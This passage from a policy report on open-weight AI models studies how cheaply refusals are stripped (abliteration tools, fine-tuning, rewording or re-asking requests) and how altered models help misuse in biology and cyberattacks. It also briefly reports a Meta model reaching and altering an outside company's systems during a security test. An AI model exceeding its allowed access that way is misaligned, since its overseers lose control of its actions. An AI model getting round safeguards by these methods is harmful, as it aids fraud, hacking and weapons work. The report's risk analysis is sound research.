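The dispute then becomes what to do when the evidence is unclear. *Responsibility follows control* proposes that a government block a release only on clear evidence both that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, its author had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed this line, though he thought one eventually would. Özcan and colleagues want evidence of safety before release. If the tests were good, the two rules would usually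 lead to the same decision. When the tests are poor, the first rule allows a release that the second would block, and running more of the same tests won't settle which is right.

The stricter rule seems right where the feared harm is mass death, because even a small chance of preventing it justifies a long delay. The rule is much harder to defend for fraud or routine hacking. Even for the worst harms, someone has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough. No developer can prove that a model will never help anyone make a weapon, so a regulator that demanded such proof would in effect ban strong open models.

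### Small risks that add up

Even with perfect measurements, a threshold can fail if each release is compared only with the models before it. Suppose that 10 novices in 100 can complete a harmful task without AI, and that a rule allows any model that helps at most two more of them succeed than the best model already available. Ten releases in a row could each add two and pass, raising the number who succeed from 10 to 30. The total increase has no set limit because the rule doesn't limit the number of releases.

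The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and suggests comparing marginal risk with a fixed level of tolerable risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed company policies and found that developers were inconsistent about whether their baseline was a world without modern AI or one that already includes the most dangerous models available. In the example above, a limit of five novices above the starting level would have stopped the third release.

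Open weights make the problem worse because they can only raise the baseline. Developers can no longer cite a dangerous closed model once its company withdraws it, but a published model remains available for good, so every later developer can cite it to argue that one more makes little difference. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call comparison with existing models "a moving target" and give OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example. OpenAI tested the model by training it to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

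Several companies have written this kind of comparison into their safety policies. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with published safety frameworks, at least six of which referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it could relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if developers include the risk they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

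There is still a good argument for judging a release by its marginal risk. If people already have an equally capable model without refusals, withholding another one protects almost nobody. Williams and colleagues agree that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but list some conditions under which this argument fails. For instance, some harms grow with the number of users, and attackers may be able to combine two models with different strengths. Outside such cases, the argument holds for a single developer, even if we measure risk against a fixed baseline. If other companies' releases have already pushed total risk too high, one more company's restraint won't bring it down.

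A fixed baseline is most useful for identifying the first release that would cross the line, where withholding does the most good. But the developer of that model has little reason to withhold it if a competitor is likely to release a similar one a month later, so the rule has to bind all developers. The cumulative problem is therefore a reason to prefer common mandatory tests to each company's own policy. It also weakens any rule that binds only American developers. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and wants the United States to develop safer ones so that it doesn't cede the field.

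Even careful frameworks can end up using a moving baseline. Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, and ask for only light measures when it is well below them. As closed models improve, a model well below the best could still be more dangerous than anything public today. They partly correct for this by telling developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed where the threshold should be.

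### Who gains from restriction

Rules that kept strong open models off the market would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* accuses the company of seeking this indirectly by asking for action against Chinese developers that train their models on the output of American ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle, but notes that it also suits a developer with plenty of capital. *Responsibility follows control* shares Brookings' worry about rules that keep newcomers out, and adds that such rules might not make anyone safer.

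Amodei answers that he opposed a ban on Chinese models that would have protected American AI companies. Closed models would also have to take the tests he proposes. But people without closed models to sell reached similar conclusions, which is better evidence. Most of Seger's co-authors worked at universities and research institutes, as do Özcan and colleagues. Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, put its name to a framework that would suspend some releases.

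Still, a test that applies to everyone can affect companies very differently. Of two equally capable models, a closed one may pass because filters and monitoring count in its favour, while an open one may fail because testers disregard its refusals. This is fair only if the closed model's safeguards work, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate. A regulator that gives closed models credit for their safeguards should therefore attack those safeguards as hard as it attacks an open model's refusals. The burden on small companies is easier to reduce, since a regulator can exempt weaker models and a public body can pay for the tests.

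So far, commercial pressure in Washington seems to have favoured open developers. MacCarthy reports that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of that model's successor, and MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to exempt the successor from the same rigorous testing just because its weights will be released.

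## How much cheaper removal has become, and when the cost matters

A cheaper way to remove refusals increases misuse only if the old cost was stopping someone who would have misused the model. Nobody seems to have counted these people, but the prices help narrow down how many there could be. Removal already cost little in 2023, and since then the skill required has fallen much more than the price.

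### Money, time and skill

In 2023 researchers fine-tuned an open model with 70 billion weights on a single graphics card, for less than $200, and cut its refusal rate to about 1 percent. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues put the cost of removing refusals from a model of that size at less than $5. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on how AI models respond to requests from terrorists, cites the 2023 result and a case in which a few dollars of paid fine-tuning removed the safety behaviour of a commercial model that ran on its provider's servers.

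The computing cost fell by a factor of roughly forty, a saving of less than $200. Neither figure includes the researchers' time, which was worth far more. Anyone with the expertise to do this work in 2023 could almost certainly have found $200, so it is hard to think of anyone for whom the lower computing cost alone would have made it possible.

Free tools that automate the work probably made more difference. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing refusals used to take a senior data scientist at a leading lab, and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. In a joint test that Alice and the Financial Times published in May 2026, a journalist with a free tool and a standard laptop removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, according to the law firm Akerman. The altered model then answered requests about biological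 agents and malware that the original had refused. The tool's maker told the newspaper that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Removing refusals from the largest models still costs much more. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that removing the model's refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised AI chip) and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that a practised team would need about 600 hours and $1,200. The model refused over 90 percent of clearly harmful requests before the change and 2 to 12 percent afterwards.

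Even the lower estimate is 240 times the 2024 figure. Model size probably explains only part of the difference. GLM-5.2 had about eleven times as many weights as the models in the $5 estimate, so the cost per weight has also risen unless GLM-5.3 is vastly bigger than GLM-5.2. Anthropic's commercial interest in closed models is unlikely to have inflated these figures, because exaggerating the cost of altering open weights would make them look less dangerous.

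Size alone has not prevented removal so far, since *Guardrails Under Test* reports a successful removal on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. But the well-known $5 price is for mid-sized models from 2024. Removal now costs almost nothing for small models, and about as much as a good laptop for one of the strongest open models if the person doing it knows how.

### What the altered models can still do

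All of this would matter less if removal ruined the model, so Arditi and colleagues gave the original and altered versions the same standard tests. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K contains school math word problems. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood. The table shows the scores before and after removal for the largest model in each of the five families.

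| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

On MMLU and GSM8K the changes are small and go in both directions, which is roughly what chance would produce. On TruthfulQA, however, all five models lost between 1 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because the test covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. If they are right, the loss is partly a side effect of the lost refusals and doesn't point to wider damage.

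These exams have short answers, and a model could pass them and still fail at a task that takes hours. Arditi and colleagues considered all their measures flawed in some way and warned that their findings might not hold for larger models. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that removal is less certain at the largest scale and can measurably degrade a model. However, Vonk reports that Anthropic's altered version of GLM-5.3 did no worse than the original on science questions. That result covers one model and is from another exam, but the model is much larger than any in the table.

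It is safest to assume that carefully removing refusals preserves nearly all of a model's ability, though some of the free copies in circulation are worse than the originals. How dangerous that ability is depends on the model and the task.

### How many copies there are

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by the end of May 2026. NPR reports that they outnumbered the models there whose refusals people had removed in other ways. The maker of the tool in the Financial Times test says people have used it to produce more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total.

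Neither number measures how many people use these models. Several listings can be versions of one original, the site has grown, and one person or automated script can download the same file many times. The 13 million downloads average about 3,700 per model, while OpenAI's unaltered gpt-oss-120b was getting more than three million downloads a month. Altered models therefore look like a niche, though one large enough to include many people with bad intentions.

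Most of what those people do can't be observed, because the models run on private machines, but NPR found a few examples. Several users on X said they used altered models to make pornography. Someone in a chat room of Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted a model's help with scam calls asked how to get around its guardrails, and another user recommended a removal tool. Schwartz mentioned legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and the counterterrorism researcher Samuel Hunter said that police might use an altered model to simulate attacks. These anecdotes don't establish which uses are common, but the forum exchange shows how the need for skill disappears in practice, because the person who wanted help with scam calls didn't have to know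 beforehand that a removal tool existed.

### Whose plans a lower price changes

Removing refusals is only one of several expenses for anyone planning harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that its price falls from $500 to $5. If a project's other costs are $50,000, the total falls from $50,500 to $50,005, or about 1 percent. If they are $100, the total falls from $600 to $105, or just over 80 percent. At these prices, the saving exceeds a tenth of the original total only if the other costs are below $4,450.

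A group equipping a laboratory, for example, has already committed so much that $495 will not affect whether it goes ahead. The same amount could matter to a person writing scam messages. Cheap removal therefore mainly adds people whose plans need little else, and they tend to have few skills or to be acting on impulse.

For some people, the time it takes to remove refusals may matter more than the money. A person in a rage who had to spend a weekend learning unfamiliar software may well calm down before finishing, but a free tool that takes ten minutes doesn't leave time for that. This difference is the main reason to think that the tools of 2026 changed more than the 2024 paper did. For the same reason, the strongest evidence that easier removal matters would come from fraud, harassment and lone attackers, and very little would come from organised weapons programmes.

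*Guardrails Under Test* reaches a similar view from the study of terrorism. It argues that an altered model on private hardware is now cheap, simple and easy to get, which is the kind of technology terrorists have historically preferred. Sceptics had cited that preference as one reason AI would not transform terrorism, and the article accepts nearly all of their argument. It focuses mainly on people who radicalise alone, for whom small amounts of help and encouragement can add up. This is a good argument that such people would find the technology attractive, but it is weaker evidence that they have adopted it, and the article itself grants that adoption of AI across the wider economy has been slow.

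Casual misusers can also leave the model alone and reword the request, which takes even less effort. The article describes a pilot test of 27 models, nearly all with their safety training intact, in which reframing requests without changing their technical content raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent. Two models without their safety training complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests of GLM-5.3, the least effective way around its safeguards required no change to the model and worked 64 percent of the time, while removal worked every time.

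So removing refusals often turns a fair chance of getting an answer into near certainty. It makes the difference between getting no answer and getting one only for people who would give up after a refusal. They are a smaller group than casual misusers as a whole, but the group probably overlaps a lot with impulsive misusers, since small obstacles stop people who give up easily.

The other costs in the example will fall too. Vonk reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. To commit a successful crime, an attacker would still need victims and a way to profit. But if models take over more of the skilled work, the cost of projects like the $50,000 example will fall towards that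 of the $100 one. The price of removal would then matter for kinds of harm where it used to be a negligible part of the total.

### Expensive hardware and free copies

The people who gain most from cheap removal can't run the best open models at home. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes, roughly 100 times the memory of a $400 laptop (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). GLM-5.3 also needs data-centre hardware, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is larger still. An impulsive user with a laptop is therefore limited to a small model, which is considerably less capable than the ones that worry governments.

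This offers some protection, though much more against individuals than against groups. Anthropic's figures imply a price of about $2 per chip per hour, so twenty chips would cost only about $40 an hour. In July 2026, *Guardrails Under Test* called size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property" and warned that the barrier would fall as soon as someone offered a powerful altered model as an online service, perhaps from a permissive jurisdiction.

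On 31 August, a startup in Palo Alto, California, launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Z.ai had announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, so the altered version went on sale within days of their release. SC Media, summarising a TechCrunch report, writes that customers can reach such models through a web browser or a programming interface. The startup's co-founder says the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers.

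For a casual user, a hosted service like this removes the hardware cost and the need for skill. It also puts a company back between the user and the model, and that company could check its customers, keep records and turn people away. In that respect, hosted access is easier to control than a download, provided that someone makes the company do these things.

Once one person has removed a model's refusals and posted the result, everyone else can download it for free. This was already true of fine-tuned models in 2023. The fall in the cost of removal from $200 to $5 therefore probably didn't add many misusers, because most of them would have downloaded someone else's copy at either price.

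For the same reason, Anthropic's $4,400 figure offers little reassurance. A high price protects a model only if no one willing to pay it would share the result, and people posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

Cheaper removal increases the supply of altered copies. When removal took a specialist and a few hundred dollars, people had reason to do it only for popular models. With a free tool, it is worth doing for almost any model small enough to run the tool on, including a company's own customised version that no outsider would have bothered to alter. Copies also appear sooner, and more people can replace one that a hosting site takes down. A developer who releases a small or mid-sized model should now expect an altered copy the same day. For the largest models, copies have so far taken days to appear.

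## How much a model without refusals helps someone do harm

A model without refusals will attempt almost any request. How much it helps depends on what information it can provide, whether the user can act on that information, and what the user could have found elsewhere. Most studies measure only one of these factors.

### Exams, simulated attacks and trials

The cheapest way to estimate how much a model could help someone do harm is to give it an exam and compare its score with those of experts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recalls that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But an exam doesn't test how well a novice could use the model, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

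For cyberattacks, researchers can test more of the job by giving a model tools and a goal, such as taking over a simulated company network, and recording how far it gets by itself. The simulations are usually easier than real attacks because nobody is defending the network. When a model gets stuck, it can also be hard to tell whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

Controlled trials, in which participants are randomly assigned either a model or only the internet, come closest to measuring uplift directly. A trial takes months, so its models are often out of date when the results appear. Trials also use harmless substitutes for the tasks people worry about.

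Each method depends on an assumption about the attacker. For example, a trial of novices with eight weeks is weak evidence of what a funded team could do in two years. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague, and proposes that they specify the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing.

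### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

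OpenAI researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two gpt-oss models. One had extra training only to stop it refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general abilities. A biology version also practised searching the web and trained on specialist material, some of it from experts. A cybersecurity version trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

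Wallace and colleagues compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, which is closed. In biology they used a copy of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. They also had a fixed threshold for comparison, OpenAI's "High" rating in biology. A model gets this rating if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, that enables them to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below this level.

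The table compares the altered model with human experts on the main biology tests. The scores for the first test come from Wallace and colleagues, and the experts' scores for the other three come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Experts' score | gpt-oss after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts (about 0% before the attack, because it refused) |
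| Multiple-choice questions on obscure practical knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below |

The altered model was better at answering questions than at working out why an experiment had failed, though a novice in a laboratory would probably need help with failed experiments more. Wallace and colleagues found that it scored one point higher than o3 on one of these tests and lower on the others. It generally outscored the open-weight models, but on most tests at least one of them already scored at or near the level of the gpt-oss model that OpenAI planned to release.

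The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a cybersecurity test, so removing refusals could not help. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

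OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level in either field, even after the attack. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a much better basis for a decision than a refusal rate. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it asked outside experts to criticise the method. The experts made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the highly urgent ones.

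The comparison with other open models is less reliable. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran some of the biology tests, found the altered gpt-oss generally ahead of R1-0528. But Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still working, and OpenAI found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished before those releases, its altered model would have looked like more of an advance.

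Wallace and colleagues did not attack the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But their attack on gpt-oss may have been weaker than it could have been, because their training material was limited and their tools were fairly simple.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, and an attacker could probably do much of this for far less than $1 million. But removing refusals mattered mainly for the openly harmful questions, because the original model seldom refused the other biology tests, which read like ordinary laboratory work.

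### The gap grows with size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, measures how the effect of removing refusals changes with a model's size. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion. For each model, they multiplied the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that it answered correctly by the share of openly dangerous requests that it complied with. The "safety gap" is the difference between this product before and after removal.

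In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing refusals hardly changed it. Removal raised compliance from under 5 percent in most of the original models to as much as 95 percent. If every altered model complied 95 percent of the time, accuracy multiplied by compliance would be 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. For most of the original models, it stayed below 0.05 at every size. A developer that tested only the originals would therefore conclude that a large model was no more dangerous than a small one.

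The measure is crude. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed every answer and complied with every request would score 0.25, and part of the gap in small models reflects guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues also measured knowledge with harmless questions and willingness with harmful ones. They acknowledge that multiplying the two may exaggerate the danger if models are worse at answering harmful questions. The increase in scores with model size is more convincing than any single score, but they found it in only two families of models, with ordinary safeguards.

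They also compared two ways of removing refusals. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while abliteration barely affected it. At least in these models, the cheaper method, abliteration, also gave the attacker a more useful model, although the team could not try it on the largest Llama.

### Novices in the laboratory and at the desk

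Two experiments published in February 2026 tested whether models help people with biology, and their results seem to conflict. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone received safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

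The models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

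Only nine people finished, so the main result is weak evidence that models do not help. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, but it is compatible with no effect or a doubling.

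The other experiment took place entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, and the share of correct answers rose by a slightly smaller factor. On a virology test, novices scored 28 percent with models and 5 percent without them. Experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22 percent, with at most half an hour per question.

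The models gave no advantage on one long virology problem, for which the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to find the right information, which is the part of the work that models help with most. That would also explain much of the difference between the two experiments, since models are very good at supplying knowledge but a beginner needs more than knowledge to keep cells alive.

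Neither experiment isolates the effect of removing refusals. In the laboratory trial, the models ran without their separate safety filters but kept their refusal training, so participants may still have met some refusals. In the computer-based study, the safeguards were on, and 89.6 percent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. A lack of complaints is only indirect evidence that the safeguards didn't get in the way, and the questions were exam problems rather than requests for a weapon. Still, if novices can get this kind of help from a model with its refusals in place, removing the refusals can't add much to that help.

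The results are also becoming outdated, because participants used models from 2025, nearly all released by that summer. GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated level with a closed model from December 2025, is probably better than the models in both experiments, and anyone with enough hardware can run it and remove its refusals. Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial to estimate the worst case.

Another gap is that both experiments studied novices. Hong and colleagues point out that people who already know a field can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. A trained biologist who wants to cause harm is much rarer than a curious amateur, but might gain more from the same model.

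### Kimi K3 and simulated cyberattacks

In July 2026 the British and American government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 while it was still available only through servers. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) ranked it well below the best closed models at hacking, but above GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in that area as of June.

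One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable closed models.

The other test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The strongest closed models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

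UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone first gets it inside and tells it to attack. They tested it in a simulation with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target. They called the results preliminary because they could run only a few tests on Moonshot's servers.

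Nobody had to remove Kimi K3's refusals for any of this, because its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attacks or carry them out. Kimi K3 is not unusual in this. When the British institute tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused, and the testers just asked again. GLM-5.3 is a partial exception, since it refused most clearly harmful requests in Anthropic's tests. Removing refusals therefore matters for some models and some ways of asking, but for others it adds very little to what users could already get.

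Estimates of uplift may also go out of date quickly. In OpenAI's tests a year before this assessment, no model had completed even an easy simulated network attack unaided. The simulations were different, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the models had clearly improved.

### What the person could have had anyway

To judge a release, evaluators need to compare the new model, without its refusals, with everything else an attacker could use. Comparing it with the same model before anyone altered it measures only the effect of removing the refusals.

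The usual baseline for measuring a model's help is a search engine. Tech Against Terrorism used this baseline in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. To estimate how much help the models added, it ran equivalent web searches automatically and compared the results with the models' answers. Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond an ordinary search.

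That figure mostly measures how often refusals fail, because all but two of the models still had their safety training. Those two can't explain the figure alone. Even if all their responses were useful, more than a quarter of the other models' responses would have been useful too, assuming each model gave the same number. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time, and in another 15 percent of cases they warned the user about the request but answered anyway.

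The pilot probably understates what a persistent user could get, since testers tried each request only once and didn't reword it after a refusal. It covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had identified, and nobody tried to act on the answers. An answer judged to go beyond a web search may still not help the person who asked for it, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to expect this.

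The results also vary by subject. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of those about planning with AI agents, operating autonomously or keeping an operation secret. Removing refusals would therefore add more help with explosives than with secrecy.

An attacker who can get around a closed model's safeguards may have little reason to use an altered open model, since the closed model will often be more capable than any open one. But the closed model's developer can still spot the misuse and stop it, while an altered open model works dependably with nobody monitoring its use. This difference matters more for a project that takes months of questions than for one that needs a single answer.

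Older open models are the third alternative, and the one that changes most quickly, because open models are only months behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and one from just under seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. The research group Epoch AI had earlier put the lag for AI abilities in general at between six months and a year.

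Open models were also cheaper to run. According to AISI, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A model that succeeds only occasionally can still be useful to an attacker who can afford many attempts.

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would reach that level between August and November, though AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether they would. In a July assessment, Kimi K3 was still well short of that level. Three weeks after the assessment came out, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the model whose smaller version produced a working Chrome attack in Anthropic's tests. Different testers used different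 methods, so these results don't prove that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than Kimi K3, but they are a good reason not to rely on the July result in December.

An assessment can also become outdated even if no new model is released, because beginners are likely to get better at using models. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using the same models, which means many of the novices could have gotten more out of them.

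### Recorded misuse

There is very little public evidence that altered models have helped people do serious harm. If they had, one might expect to find cases by now. Apart from pornography, the examples NPR collected show people planning harm or looking for help, and none describes a completed crime.

There is more evidence of serious misuse of AI in general. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. That count covers AI tools of every kind, so it can't show how much altered models contributed. It also doesn't establish that the attacks would have failed without AI. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite their guardrails.

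The record probably overrepresents misuse of closed models, because their developers can see suspicious requests, investigate accounts and publish what they find. Tse and colleagues explain that developers of open-weight models can't detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Investigators may learn that someone used an altered model only if they seize the computer or the user talks about it. Court cases also appear months or years after the events, so they provide little evidence about models released in 2026.

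The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that altered models are harmless, and it is weaker for some harms than for others. A successful biological attack would be hard to miss, and none of these sources reports one involving an altered model. Fraud and harassment were common before these models existed, so altered models could have substantially increased either without anyone being able to trace the increase to them.

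## Whether safeguards can survive changes to the weights

Cheap refusal removal would matter much less if safeguards could survive changes to a model's weights. Researchers have tried two approaches. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusals, or the suppression of dangerous knowledge, hard to undo, but it has failed most outside tests so far. Data filtering keeps hazardous material out of the training data, so that a model has less dangerous information to provide once its refusals are removed. This looks more promising, but the best evidence for it comes from small models and covers only biology.

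Researchers usually measure a safeguard's resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps needed to undo it. In each step, the training program runs the model on a small batch of examples, measures its error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It chooses the adjustments by computing a gradient, which lists how quickly the error would rise if each weight increased. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo even the best ordinary safety training within dozens of steps. A defence that held for thousands of steps would be a large improvement.

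### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. They start with a model that already has some safeguard and attack a copy of it by fine-tuning. They then measure how much harmful ability the attack recovered, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. In the main experiments they repeated this 750 times, with simulated attacks of 64 steps each. The training looks for weights that make the following quantity as small as possible:

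L(θ) = λ₁ · E[H(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is what the weights become after a simulated attack. H is a penalty that grows with the harmful ability of the attacked model, and E is an average over attacks drawn at random from a chosen set. R is a penalty for damage to harmless abilities. The fixed numbers λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each penalty counts, and for biology they were 4 and 1. The penalty for damage has two parts:

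R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖²]

In this formula, x is a piece of harmless text, and E is an average over many such pieces. The term ℓ(θ, x) is the model's error in predicting the words of x, and h(θ, x) is the list of its activations while it processes x. The weights just before this training began are θ₀. The double bars measure the distance between the two lists of activations, so the second part penalises the model for processing harmless text differently from before.

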